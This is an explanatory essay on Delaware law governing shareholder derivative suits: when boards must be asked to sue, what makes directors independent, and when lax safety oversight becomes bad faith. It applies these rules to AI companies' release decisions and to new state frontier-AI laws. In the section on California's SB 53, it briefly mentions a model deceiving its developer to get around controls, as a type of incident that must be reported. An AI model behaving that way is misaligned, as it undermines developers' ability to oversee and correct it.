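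This also determines who controls the company's claim against a careless chief executive, who as an officer can still owe the company damages. The chief executive is disqualified under the second question, but equally careless outside directors are not. They keep control of the claim unless enough of them depend on the chief executive or have a conflict of their own.

The same reasoning probably applies to a derivative suit for an injunction against a careless release. An order delaying a launch would not cost the directors money, so they would generally still be able to consider a shareholder's demand. The shareholder would therefore have to make that demand before suing, even as the release date approached.

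The pension fund in *Zuckerberg* objected that the court was making it too easy for controllers to push unfair deals through a board. Courts presume that a deal between a company and its controller needs the strictest review, under which the controller must prove that the deal was entirely fair. The fund argued that shareholders challenging such a deal should automatically be excused from first asking the board to sue. The court disagreed because the demand rule determines who decides whether to sue, which is a separate question from how strictly courts review the deal. It added that an impartial board might reasonably decline to spend time and money even on a claim the company would probably win.

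The fund lost its suit because it didn't disqualify enough directors. Facebook didn't argue that Zuckerberg, Andreessen or Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, could judge the demand, and the fund accepted that two of the newer directors could. To disqualify a majority of the nine, the fund had to raise a reasonable doubt about two of the remaining four. The court found that it had failed to do so for at least three of them.

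### Pleading the facts without discovery

In most civil cases, a plaintiff can start with a fairly general complaint and use discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony, to fill in the details. But Court of Chancery Rule 23.1 requires a derivative plaintiff who made no demand on the board to state why "with particularity." The judge decides whether those reasons are sufficient before ordinary discovery begins.

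At this stage the judge accepts the specific facts in the complaint as true and draws reasonable inferences from them in the plaintiff's favour, but disregards labels and conclusions such as "The directors ignored safety." The judge can draw an inference from a specific fact, such as "On 3 March the directors received a memo reporting that the safeguards had failed, and the minutes record no discussion of it."

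A shareholder would need documents to support the second sentence, and a section 220 request now mostly produces formal board materials. The pension fund in *Zuckerberg* had an unusual amount of material because it could repeat much of what the class action had alleged, including the text messages. Few shareholders complaining about a model release would have anything similar.

### The Trade Desk case

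A pay award at The Trade Desk, an online advertising company, tested the rule. In October 2021 the board granted Jeff Green, its co-founder and chief executive, options on up to 4% of the company's stock if the share price rose by about 400% within ten years. The company valued the grant at $819 million, and it could be worth up to $5.2 billion, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court’s Dismissal in Trade Desk Derivative Suit* (2025). Green controlled most of the votes, and the board did not ask shareholders to approve the award.

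Several shareholders sued without making a demand on the board in *In re The Trade Desk, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a case before Court of Chancery judge Fioravanti (2025). The board had eight members, so the plaintiffs had to show that at least four could not consider a demand impartially. Nobody disputed that Green counted toward the four or that one outside director did not, so the plaintiffs needed three of the remaining six.

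The plaintiffs argued that four of the six directors were beholden to Green. The court agreed about David Pickles, the chief technology officer, who had worked with Green since 2007 and earned $7.24 million in 2021. It found the other three directors' ties too weak or too vaguely described. One of them was a venture investor whose fund had turned less than $2 million into more than $100 million by backing the company, so a director can owe a large past profit to a founder's success and still be independent in the court's view.

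That made two, so the plaintiffs turned to the second question and argued that five directors faced liability because they had approved the grant with a "controlled mindset". The phrase comes from *Southern Peru*, a 2011 case in which a committee negotiating with a controlling shareholder gave up options before raising them. According to the plaintiffs, Green or Green's lawyer had attended parts of the pay committee's meetings, and the committee knew that Green would have stayed without the award. The committee's consultant had also initially modelled a grant half the size.

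Fioravanti held that a controlled mindset is, by itself, at most carelessness, and the company's charter protected directors from damages for carelessness. To count the directors toward bypassing the board, the plaintiffs needed specific facts suggesting bad faith, and Green's presence at meetings wasn't enough. The complaint described no threats and no manipulation of the timetable. The consultant had raised the idea of a large grant at a meeting without Green, and some of the final terms were harder for Green to meet than those in the first model. The judge said the point that Green would have stayed anyway was "a decent argument on unfair price", but a weak one on bad faith.

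The plaintiffs appealed, arguing that the judge had treated Green like an ordinary chief executive instead of a controller. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re The Trade Desk, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025), a one-paragraph order issued on November 6, affirmed the dismissal for the reasons the lower court gave. Senate Bill 21's wider protection for insider deals did not affect the case because the shareholders had sued in 2022, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Court Dismisses Derivative Challenge to The Trade Desk CEO’s Compensation Award* (2025).

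A complaint that a founder attended the safety committee's meetings and argued for an early launch would resemble the one against Green and would probably fare no better. Plaintiffs would need something closer to a founder threatening to replace reluctant directors, who then suddenly changed their votes when nothing about the model had changed.

### Does the rule stop the right suits?

Critics object that the rule stops sound claims along with weak ones, and the Trade Desk case is good evidence for them. Green, the company's controller, received an enormous award that the law presumed he would have to prove fair. The award might have survived a trial, but the case ended before he had to prove anything. In the litigation over Elon Musk's 2018 pay at Tesla, the defendants chose not to seek dismissal on demand grounds, and the case went to trial. The Court of Chancery found the award unfair,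 though the Delaware Supreme Court later restored it, holding that cancelling it was the wrong remedy.

Defenders reply that without the rule, lawyers could file weak suits and collect settlements from companies that want to avoid the cost of discovery. One shareholder suit cost Facebook about $90 million, but it also led the company to abandon a plan most minority shareholders opposed, so it is an awkward example for the defenders.

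The reply is strongest on the second question, where a plaintiff must show that the claims against the directors have some merit. It is weaker on the first and third, because a director's salary or friendships have little bearing on whether a claim is good. A strong claim against a chief executive fails the test if most of the board is impartial, and a fairly weak one can pass if most of the board works for the chief executive. Counting dismissed suits wouldn't settle the argument, since some shareholders with good claims expect to lose on the demand requirement and never file.

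An impartial board can also have a good reason not to sue over a release, even if the claim is strong. If people injured by a model are suing the company, the company's lawyers will be arguing that the release was reasonable. If the company also sued its chief executive, it would have to argue that the release was reckless, and the injured people's lawyers would quote that argument.

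## What makes a director disinterested and independent

A director is disinterested in a decision if they have no material personal stake in it, and independent if they have no ties to anyone with such a stake that are strong enough to sway their judgment. A director can be one without being the other. Courts look at both when a shareholder claims that a board can't fairly decide whether to sue its own members.

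### A stake of one's own and a tie to someone else's

A director is "interested" when they are on both sides of a deal or expect a benefit from it that other shareholders won't share. Avoiding a loss counts as a benefit. The stake also has to be material, meaning large enough to influence that particular director. A $150,000 consulting fee could sway a retired professor but would mean little to a billionaire.

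The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes an independent director as one who bases decisions on their corporate merits and isn't financially or personally "beholden" to someone else with a stake in the decision.

Suppose an AI company's founder privately owns a reseller that will earn $30 million if the company's next model ships by June. The chief technology officer gains nothing from the reseller but depends on a salary that the founder can cut off, so the officer is disinterested but not independent. An outside director who barely knows the founder but owns a fifth of the reseller is independent but not disinterested.

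The officer's dependence on the founder might not matter without the reseller, because a tie counts only if the person at the other end has a stake in the decision or faces serious liability for it. A rise in the value of the founder's shares after a good launch isn't such a stake. A shareholder who challenges an ordinary release could therefore prove that half the board is devoted to the founder and still fail. The complaint would also need other evidence, such as proof that the founder hid test results.

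Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, uses the single term "disinterested director" to cover both disinterestedness and independence. Such a director isn't on either side of the deal, doesn't stand to gain or lose materially from it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. The relationship can be "familial, financial, professional, employment, or other", and it is material if a reasonable person would expect it to impair the director's objectivity. A director who meets this definition is both disinterested and independent in the older sense, though judges still use the two words separately.

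### What the stock exchanges mean by independent

In everyday speech, an independent director is someone who doesn't work for the company. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq use a stricter definition, which most of a listed company's directors must meet unless the company has a controlling shareholder and claims an exemption.

Under Nasdaq and NYSE rules, a director is generally not independent if, within the past three years, the director worked for the company, was paid more than $120,000 by it in any twelve months apart from board fees, or had a spouse, parent, child or sibling who was one of its executive officers. Large business dealings between the company and the director's firm can also disqualify a director, but the two exchanges set different limits. Suppose a director runs a bank with $20 billion in revenue, and the bank pays $300 million a year to an AI company with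 $5 billion in revenue. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue, here $250 million, so the director fails. The NYSE's limit is 2% of the revenue of the director's firm, here $400 million, so the director passes. Both exchanges also require the board to decide that no other relationship with the company compromises the director's independence.

Stock exchanges judge a director's independence by ties to the company in general, while Delaware courts consider ties to a particular person in connection with a particular decision. A director can therefore be independent under one test but not the other.

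| Director | Outsider in the everyday sense? | Independent under exchange rules? | Able to judge a claim against the founder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder's close friend of fifty years, with no business ties | Yes | Usually | Probably not |
| A finance chief who retired four years ago | No | Usually | Probably, unless there is a deeper tie |
| The head of a customer that provides 6% of revenue | Yes | Not on Nasdaq | Probably |

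### How courts weigh friendships and debts

In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court made it hard to challenge a director's independence on the basis of friendship. A shareholder of Martha Stewart's media company sued on its behalf, claiming that Stewart had damaged it by selling shares in another company, ImClone, and by making statements about the sale. Stewart held about 94% of the votes. The complaint described directors as Stewart's friends, citing a wedding they had attended and a magazine article about one of the friendships. The court held that neither moving in the same circles nor Stewart's power to vote directors out was enough to cast doubt on their independence. The shareholder had to plead facts suggesting that a director would rather risk their own reputation than the relationship.

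Shareholders can meet that bar. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), shareholders of the games company Zynga sued after its controlling shareholder, Mark Pincus, and other insiders sold stock shortly before the price fell. One director and her husband owned a private plane together with Pincus. The Delaware Supreme Court revived the suit, reasoning that people who share a plane have to cooperate closely over an expensive personal asset and are probably close friends. The court could infer this from the unusual fact of co-ownership, even though the complaint didn't say how often they socialized.

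The court also doubted the independence of two directors who were partners in a venture capital firm that had invested in both Zynga and a company co-founded by Pincus's wife. Zynga's own board had not classed the two as independent under Nasdaq's rules. Failing Nasdaq's test doesn't settle whether a director is independent under Delaware law, but the court saw little reason to treat the two as independent when their own board had not.

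Gratitude can also compromise a director's independence. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker that the Kruse family had run for decades. W.J. Rankin, a director, had started as an assistant to the chief executive's father and risen to finance chief over 28 years. The family had also led a fundraising campaign that persuaded a local college to name a building after him. The trial judge considered Rankin independent, partly because he had once voted against the chief executive over who should chair the board. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that such a vote is much easier than deciding to sue a member of the family to which one owes a career. This changed the outcome because the trial judge had found the shareholder one director short of the number needed for the suit to proceed.

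Courts consider a director's ties to an interested person together. A job under that person is usually the strongest evidence against independence, since losing it would cost the director an income. In a 2015 case involving the Sanchez family's energy companies, the Delaware Supreme Court weighed a director's 50-year friendship with the chairman together with the director's job at a company over which the chairman had substantial control, though either tie might have looked weaker alone.

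### The heightened presumption in Section 144

Directors have long started with a presumption of independence. In March 2025, Senate Bill 21 strengthened it for some directors of listed companies. Three conditions apply under section 144(d)(2):

- the company has stock on a national exchange
- its board has determined that the director meets the exchange's independence criteria
- the director is not a party to the act or transaction at issue

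A shareholder can rebut the presumption that a director is disinterested and independent only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest or a material relationship with someone who has one. If the dispute involves a controlling shareholder, the presumption applies only if the board also applied the exchange's criteria to the director's ties with that shareholder, as if the shareholder were the company. It is not enough that an interested person nominated or voted for the director.

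The outside directors of Meta and Alphabet can qualify for the heightened presumption, as can Anthropic's since its November 2026 share offering. OpenAI Group has no listed stock, so its directors have only the ordinary presumption. Read literally, the section covers decisions a company made before it listed. An early Anthropic investor who sued now over the May 2025 release of Claude Opus 4 might therefore face the heightened presumption, although the company was private at the time.

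The new law soon faced a constitutional challenge. Clearway Energy had bought assets from its majority shareholder in April 2024, with the approval of a committee whose members met the NYSE's criteria but without a shareholder vote. A shareholder sued in May 2025, after the law had changed. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) sent the constitutional questions to the state's Supreme Court because no Delaware court had answered them. The challengers argued that the law's safe harbours, which protect insider deals from damages and court orders if a company follows certain steps, stripped the Court of Chancery of its constitutional powers. They also objected to applying the law to earlier deals.

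The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) reports that the decision was unanimous. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Revised DGCL § 144* (2026), the justices held that the law left the lower court's jurisdiction intact. The questions before the court concerned the safe harbours, not the heightened presumption, so a challenge to the presumption alone is still possible, though *Rutledge* makes success look unlikely.

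### The founder's $50 million grant

On June 15, in *Ayers v. Foley*, Court of Chancery judge Lori Will (2026) became the first judge to apply the heightened presumption. William Foley, the founder and chairman of the title insurer Fidelity National Financial, had told a reporter he planned to move away from public companies, and then asked for $60 million in stock as part of an arrangement to stay. Two directors concluded from a consultant's research that $44 million matched the market. The parties agreed on $50 million over three years, and a second committee of two directors reviewed and approved the grant.

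Patrick Ayers, a shareholder, sued without first making a demand on the board. The board had eleven members, so Ayers had to disqualify six. Foley counted as one because nobody disputed that $50 million was a material benefit. Ayers conceded that five others were independent of Foley, so he had to disqualify all five who remained.

Ayers failed to show that three of the directors lacked independence, which defeated the argument. The three sat with Foley on other companies' boards and had invested alongside him in the Vegas Golden Knights, a hockey team. Two had also invested in the entity that owned Foley's stakes in European football clubs. Ayers argued that co-owning a sports team is more exclusive than co-owning a plane, as in Zynga. The judge was not persuaded, because the complaint didn't explain how the small, non-voting stakes in the hockey team gave Foley any power over the directors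 or how much money they had at risk. The comparison with Zynga is fairly weak anyway, because passive investors in a team don't have to coordinate its use as co-owners of a plane do.

The opinion also settled, at least for now, what the new wording means. Court rules already required "particularized" facts, so "substantial" had to add something. The judge decided that it refers to a fact's importance and that "volume alone cannot substitute for materiality", so many trivial connections to a founder do not add up to a material one.

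The judge's ruling on the presumption's scope matters more for safety decisions, because the safe harbours have little to do with ordinary model releases. The judge held that the presumption applies whenever a court decides whether a shareholder must make a demand, because the sentence creating it, unlike other parts of Section 144, is not limited to the safe harbours or to that section. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144*, Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, a firm that advises many technology companies, call the ruling "welcome comfort" for directors.

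The court dismissed every claim about Foley's grant, but a claim over what the directors had paid themselves survived. In 2024 each outside director received a special $100,000 stock award, and the complaint alleged that the directors' average pay was 67% above the median at comparable companies. The company conceded that the directors couldn't judge a demand about their own pay. The claim for breach of duty continues against the committee members who set the pay, but no longer against the directors who only received it. All of them, including Foley, may still have to return excessive annual pay.

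Ayers tried to treat the two awards as one decision because every director got something. That would have disqualified the whole board, but the judge found no facts linking the awards. National Law Review's *Delaware Sees First Court Challenge Under Enhanced Director Safeguards* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make such bundling harder in general. If an AI company's board approved a risky release and its own stock awards at the same meeting, a shareholder would need evidence that the directors approved one in exchange for the other.

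The same judge showed in August that a shareholder can rebut the presumption. Will (2026), in *Dodiya v. Franklin*, considered the sale of Whole Earth Brands, a maker of sweeteners, to a firm controlled by the father of Whole Earth's former chief executive. Irwin Simon, the company's chairman, had secretly negotiated a $1.4 million consulting deal with the buyer. Denise Faltischek, a director who met Nasdaq's criteria, had earned more than $20 million working for Simon over more than two decades and still reported to him at another company. The judge found those facts substantial enough to rebut the presumption. Ira Lamel had earned about $12 million as Simon's finance chief but had stopped working for him in 2014, and the judge held that a business relationship ten years in the past wouldn't compromise his objectivity.

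Faltischek still won dismissal. There was no sign that Faltischek had known about Simon's consulting deal while negotiating the sale, and a director can't act to advance an interest she doesn't know exists. The judge also refused to treat Faltischek's tie to Simon, plus Simon's old tie to the buyer, as a tie between Faltischek and the buyer.

Neither opinion decided how the presumption works when a conflict comes from possible liability rather than profit, because Ayers had given up any argument about liability. A chief executive who hid test results may have no private stake in the release but a lot to lose in the lawsuit. The statute refers to a material interest "in such act or transaction", so a shareholder could argue that the presumption doesn't protect the chief executive's friends on the board. The company would reply that avoiding a detriment counts as an interest.

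### Five kinds of AI company director

A director whose firm is a large customer would probably count as both disinterested and independent for an ordinary release, because the firm gets the same better model as every other customer. That would change if the firm had negotiated something special, such as a $200 million rebate if the model ships this year. The firm would then have a stake in the release that shareholders generally don't share, and the director depends on the firm for a living. A director who exceeds the exchange's limit on business dealings would lose the heightened presumption but keep the ordinary one.

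Nomination by an investor or chip supplier is, by itself, almost no evidence against a director's independence, and the statute now makes this explicit. Most directors owe their seats to someone with votes. The director's employment matters more. If a board were deciding whether to pause a training run that would use $10 billion of a supplier's chips, the supplier would have a clear interest in continuing, so a court would probably disqualify its vice president. It would probably accept a retired judge whom the supplier had nominated and who had no other dealings with it. A partner at an investment fund is usually less likely to be disqualified than the supplier's vice president, because the fund gains from a release along with the other shareholders. But the partner can have a conflict if the fund's shares have special rights, for instance if a quick sale of the company would repay the fund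 and leave ordinary shareholders with little.

A director who owns equity in a rival lab may gain or lose depending on what the board decides. If $15 million of a director's $40 million fortune is in a competing lab, a six-month delay would give the director a benefit that other shareholders wouldn't get. A court would probably disqualify that director from judging a complaint about the delay. In a suit over a hasty release, the same shares give the director no reason to protect the people responsible, because the release hurt the rival. A $15 million stake probably wouldn't count in either suit if the director were worth $5 billion.

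An academic who shares the founders' beliefs is independent under Delaware law, because agreement is not a material interest and is hard to call a relationship. Money from the founders could change this, but only if it matters to the academic. In a 2005 case about JPMorgan Chase, the Court of Chancery accepted the independence of a director who ran a museum that the bank supported, because the complaint didn't explain how the donations would affect the director's decisions. For the same reason, a founder's gift to a large university would probably not undermine the academic's independence. A founder who pays for the academic's entire laboratory, and could stop next year, has much more influence.

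A founder's sibling would almost certainly lack independence from a founder with a stake in the matter. In the Whole Earth case, the judge found it plain that a son lacked independence from his father. But if the founder has no private interest in a release and no serious risk of liability for it, the family tie would not disqualify the sibling from judging a demand over the release, even though the exchanges would not class a chief executive's sibling as independent.

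### Shared beliefs

Delaware courts consider money, family, friendship and jobs, but on a safety decision those may matter less than what a director thinks about AI. An academic who has argued for ten years that the world urgently needs more powerful models may be harder to persuade of a delay than someone with $1 million in stock. Founders can fill a board with such people, and all of them might qualify for the heightened presumption.

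The law's defenders reasonably reply that the rules are meant to identify directors who would put somebody's private interests ahead of the company's. A director who sincerely believes that a release is good for the company may be wrong, but isn't disloyal. If strong beliefs disqualified directors, they would also disqualify those who think AI is dangerous, as defendants would quickly point out. That would leave directors with no strong opinion about the company's main product, who are probably not the right people to trust with a decision about biological weapons.

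This answer works less well for a director whose belief is about the technology rather than the company, such as one who wants advanced AI to arrive soon even if the company suffers for it. The duty of good faith does cover that director, since acting for a purpose contrary to the company's interests is bad faith. But bad faith would be very hard to prove, because such a director can nearly always say, and may well believe, that what is good for AI is good for the company.

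Courts consider more than money when they judge whether a director is independent. In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, the Court of Chancery considered two Stanford professors whom the board had appointed to investigate insider-trading claims against fellow directors. Several of those directors had close ties to Stanford, one as a professor and others as donors. The judge, Leo Strine, wrote that people act out of love, friendship and collegiality, and that some follow a creed or a set of moral values. The court found that the professors had not proved their independence, which they had to do because they formed a special litigation committee. In an ordinary dispute over whether a shareholder must ask the board to sue before suing on the company's behalf, the shareholder has the burden of proof. Showing only that directors share a creed would almost certainly not be enough.

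Shared beliefs tend to produce connections that courts recognise. People who agree about AI often work at the same few organisations, fund one another's research, share houses and marry each other. A shareholder who suspects a board of being too close to its founder should look for those connections and base the complaint on them rather than on the shared beliefs.

Courts are probably right not to judge directors by their opinions, but this means a lawsuit can do little about a board whose members all agree. The remedy is to elect directors who disagree, and at a company like Meta the founder decides whether that happens.

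## When poor safety oversight becomes bad faith

Most charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so unless outside directors acted in bad faith, they seldom face a serious risk of liability or lose the power to judge a shareholder's demand because of it. After a disaster, shareholders usually try to show bad faith through an oversight claim, which accuses directors of knowingly failing to oversee the company.

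### What an oversight claim has to show

The claim takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million over allegations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1996 the Court of Chancery approved a settlement and explained that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them, and that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight makes them liable.

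In *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court upheld the dismissal of a suit against fifteen current and former directors, because the bank had a reporting system and the directors had no warning that it was failing. Under *Stone*, directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders who accuse a board of failing to monitor usually point to red flags, which are warnings that the directors received and ignored.

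Liability requires that the directors knew they weren't doing their job, whether the board had no monitoring system or ignored its warnings. The Caremark shareholders had accused their directors of breaching the duty of care, but Morris James explains that *Stone* placed oversight under the duty of loyalty, with good faith as one element of it. Shareholders can therefore still bring the claim at companies with exculpation clauses. This classification also makes the claim very hard to win. If an inadequate monitoring system were enough, a shareholder could relabel almost any careless decision as careless oversight, and exculpation clauses would no longer protect directors.

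Directors rarely admit in writing that they are neglecting their duties, so judges infer the neglect from how central the risk was to the business and what the board did about it.

### Blue Bell and the 737 MAX

Four well-known decisions since 2019 involved very different levels of oversight.

| Company and year of decision | What went wrong | What the board had in place | Did the claim against the directors survive? |
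|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell, ice cream (2019) | Listeria killed three customers | No committee or regular reporting on food safety | Yes |
| Boeing (2021) | Two crashes killed 346 people | No committee or regular reporting on aircraft safety | Yes |
| SolarWinds, software (2022) | Hackers reached up to 18,000 customers | Two committees responsible, one briefing in 26 months | No |
| Boeing (2026) | A panel blew off in flight, causing eight minor injuries | A safety committee, and safety on every board agenda | No |

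The outbreak behind the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) forced Blue Bell to recall all its products, stop production at every plant and lay off more than a third of its workers. Inspections had already found increasingly serious problems, but according to Mondaq there was no record that the board had ever discussed them. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations. The court answered that this "does not imply that the board implemented a system to monitor food safety", as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports. Because the company made only ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and the court could infer bad faith from the board's lack of any effort to monitor it. The case later settled for $60 million.

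An AI company with excellent safety staff could make the same mistake. The company could comply with the law by running every required test, but if the directors never heard the results, the board would not be monitoring safety.

Boeing's board was in a similar position when it approved the 737 MAX in August 2011. According to three people at the meeting, no director asked whether the plane's larger engines raised safety concerns. The engines tended to push the nose up, so engineers added software that pushed it down when a single unreliable sensor triggered it. Employees' safety complaints went to an internal review body with no link to the board. The audit committee, which handled risk, never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX before regulators grounded it in 2019.

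After the first crash, in October 2018, management took a week to contact the directors. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, told them the fleet was safe and denied a newspaper report that Boeing had withheld information about the software. The board did not set up its own safety reporting until April 2019, after the second crash.

*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) held that shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no safety reporting system and that it ignored the red flag of the first 737 MAX crash. The complaint also alleged that David Calhoun, the lead director, falsely told interviewers that the board had met very quickly after that crash and considered grounding the fleet. Directors who falsely claim to have overseen safety probably know what they should have done, so they can't easily plead ignorance.

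The claims against Boeing's officers failed because shareholders had not shown that the board was incapable of suing them. Courts assess this question, known as demand futility, separately for each claim, so the suit continued against the directors but not against the executives who knew most about the plane. The directors settled for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing. That was about 1% of the more than $22.5 billion that Boeing estimated in 2020 it had already lost. Boeing also agreed to reforms, including a permanent board committee on aerospace safety.

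### Why Boeing's board won the second case

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers repairing rivets had removed its four bolts without replacing them or recording the removal. Three pension funds sued, and the case went to the same judge, who had since joined the Delaware Supreme Court but was sitting in Chancery. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the suit on August 13.

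This time the directors had been paying attention to safety. They discussed it at every meeting, and the new committee, whose members had relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Management was supposed to report serious incidents to the board or the committee within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. In October 2023 the board approved a $100 million investment in Spirit AeroSystems, a struggling supplier whose defective parts had caused much of the repair work.

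The funds had obtained Boeing's records under section 220 and filled 95 pages of their complaint with what they called red flags. Zurn worried that this approach would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. A red flag has to warn that the company is breaking the law or heading for a disaster, and the need to act must be so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The reports fell short for several reasons:

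- Many described business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic and work done out of sequence.
- Others told the directors too little. They knew that the aviation regulator had opened compliance actions, but the complaint didn't show that they knew any of these concerned missing records of removed parts.
- Some had no connection with the missing bolts, including reports about debris left in planes and retaliation against staff.

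The funds' best evidence was probably about "stamping", in which employees certify that they have completed a required manufacturing step. Reports in 2022 and 2023 listed improper stamping as part of a high-priority risk, and according to the 2023 report to directors, efforts to fix it had not yet produced meaningful improvement. But management had investigated the causes, retrained staff and introduced new tools. Zurn therefore saw a risk that management was working on, and failing to fix a problem despite trying is not bad faith.

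The funds also argued that the board had set production targets Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They modelled this argument on a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive was accused of knowingly breaking mine-safety laws to cut costs. The judge found nothing comparable at Boeing, which had delayed its targets several times when problems arose. A federal court had allowed related securities claims to proceed, but that didn't help the funds. Those claims concerned what Boeing told investors about safety, and the court's order didn't explain why it thought the directors might have acted knowingly.

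In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues stress the value of detailed records that show an engaged board. They represented Boeing and the other defendants, but their advice is sound. It is fair to object that Boeing's directors read for two years about a problem that wasn't getting better, and that reading about it protected them, but the opposite rule would probably be worse. If every frank report could become evidence against the directors, they would ask for fewer frank reports.

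An AI company whose board has an active safety committee looks much more like Boeing in 2024 than Boeing in 2018. To show bad faith, its shareholders would need to find a specific warning that reached the directors, went unanswered and concerned the harm that followed.

### SolarWinds and criminals who misuse a product

SolarWinds' board did far less than Boeing's later board and still won in court. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), shareholders sued after hackers, reportedly Russian, hid malicious code in the company's software updates and the stock fell by almost 40%. The company had used the password "solarwinds123" until late 2019. The full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's share offering and the discovery of the attack.

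The court accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for a company like SolarWinds and that the board's conduct was far from ideal. But SolarWinds had not violated positive law (binding statutes and regulations). The plaintiffs cited SEC guidance on disclosing cyber risks and a New York Stock Exchange guide, neither of which required particular security measures. SolarWinds was also the victim of a crime, and how much to spend on keeping criminals out is ordinarily a business decision.

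The court didn't find bad faith in the board's reporting arrangements either. Nobody had told the directors about the password, but two genuine committees had responsibility for cybersecurity and one had received a briefing, so the company had a reporting system, even if a poor one. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (Valihura, 2023).

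A committee that exists mainly on paper gives less protection. The audit committee of Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric-vehicle parts, received auditors' warnings for years without acting on them, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*. In 2020 the Court of Chancery let an oversight claim against Kandi's directors proceed.

SolarWinds is a difficult precedent for anyone who wants to sue over the misuse of an AI model. If criminals use a chatbot to plan an attack, the company's lawyers will argue that it, like SolarWinds, was harmed by someone else's crime. The comparison is imperfect because hackers used SolarWinds' product as a way in, whereas a model might supply the dangerous knowledge itself. The court left open whether an oversight claim could rest on business risk alone, and could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which it might. The Edmond & Lily Safra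 Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* argues that AI could plausibly qualify, given how much harm it might do. A model that could help kill thousands of people would be an extreme case, but a plaintiff would still have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

### Lawful risks and knowing violations

As long as no law forbids the release, the business judgment rule almost certainly protects a board that questions its testers and accepts a 2% chance that a new model will help someone carry out a serious attack.

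Suppose directors learn that management has not reported a safety incident that state law requires it to report, and they agree to say nothing until after the launch. They have knowingly let the company break the law, which is bad faith even if the incident hurt nobody and the launch earns far more than the fine.

Fiduciary duties protect the company and its shareholders, and Delaware judges leave it to legislators and regulators to decide which risks a company may not take. The outcome may therefore seem backwards, since the board that accepts the 2% risk puts the public in much more danger.

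Directors who take a lawful risk can still lose that protection. The definition of a red flag includes a warning that the company is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", so directors might be liable if they hear that a lawful release will probably ruin the company and refuse to discuss the warning. Such cases are rare and hard to prove, and plaintiffs do much better when they can name the law the company broke.

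### Safety duties that are now law

Until recently, hardly any American law dealt specifically with the catastrophic risks of AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first major state law to do so. It covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

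Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Large developers must periodically send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

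California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and penalizes those that don't. Developers may still amend a framework, but they must publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's October 2024 revision of how its safety levels worked would therefore be lawful today if the company published and explained it in time, but releasing a model in breach of a promise still in the framework would be a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to break.

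Where no such law applies, ignoring a framework is not illegal, just as it was not illegal for SolarWinds to ignore the stock exchange's guide. But the framework can still be good evidence of what directors knew. If it promises extra safeguards for any model that crosses a test threshold, and the board hears that a model has crossed it, the directors can hardly claim that they didn't recognise the warning. Their best defence would be minutes showing that they discussed the threshold and had reasons for thinking it too strict.

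New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawmakers amended the act to follow California's law closely, so a developer that breaks its own framework will probably violate New York's law too.

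Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The audits could do more for shareholders than the fines. Boeing's directors heard about most of their problems from managers who were also explaining how they would fix them. An outside auditor's finding that an AI company is not following its own framework would be much harder to dismiss as a general operational risk. Directors who read it and did nothing would face a serious risk of liability, while those who ordered a fix that didn't work would probably be safe.

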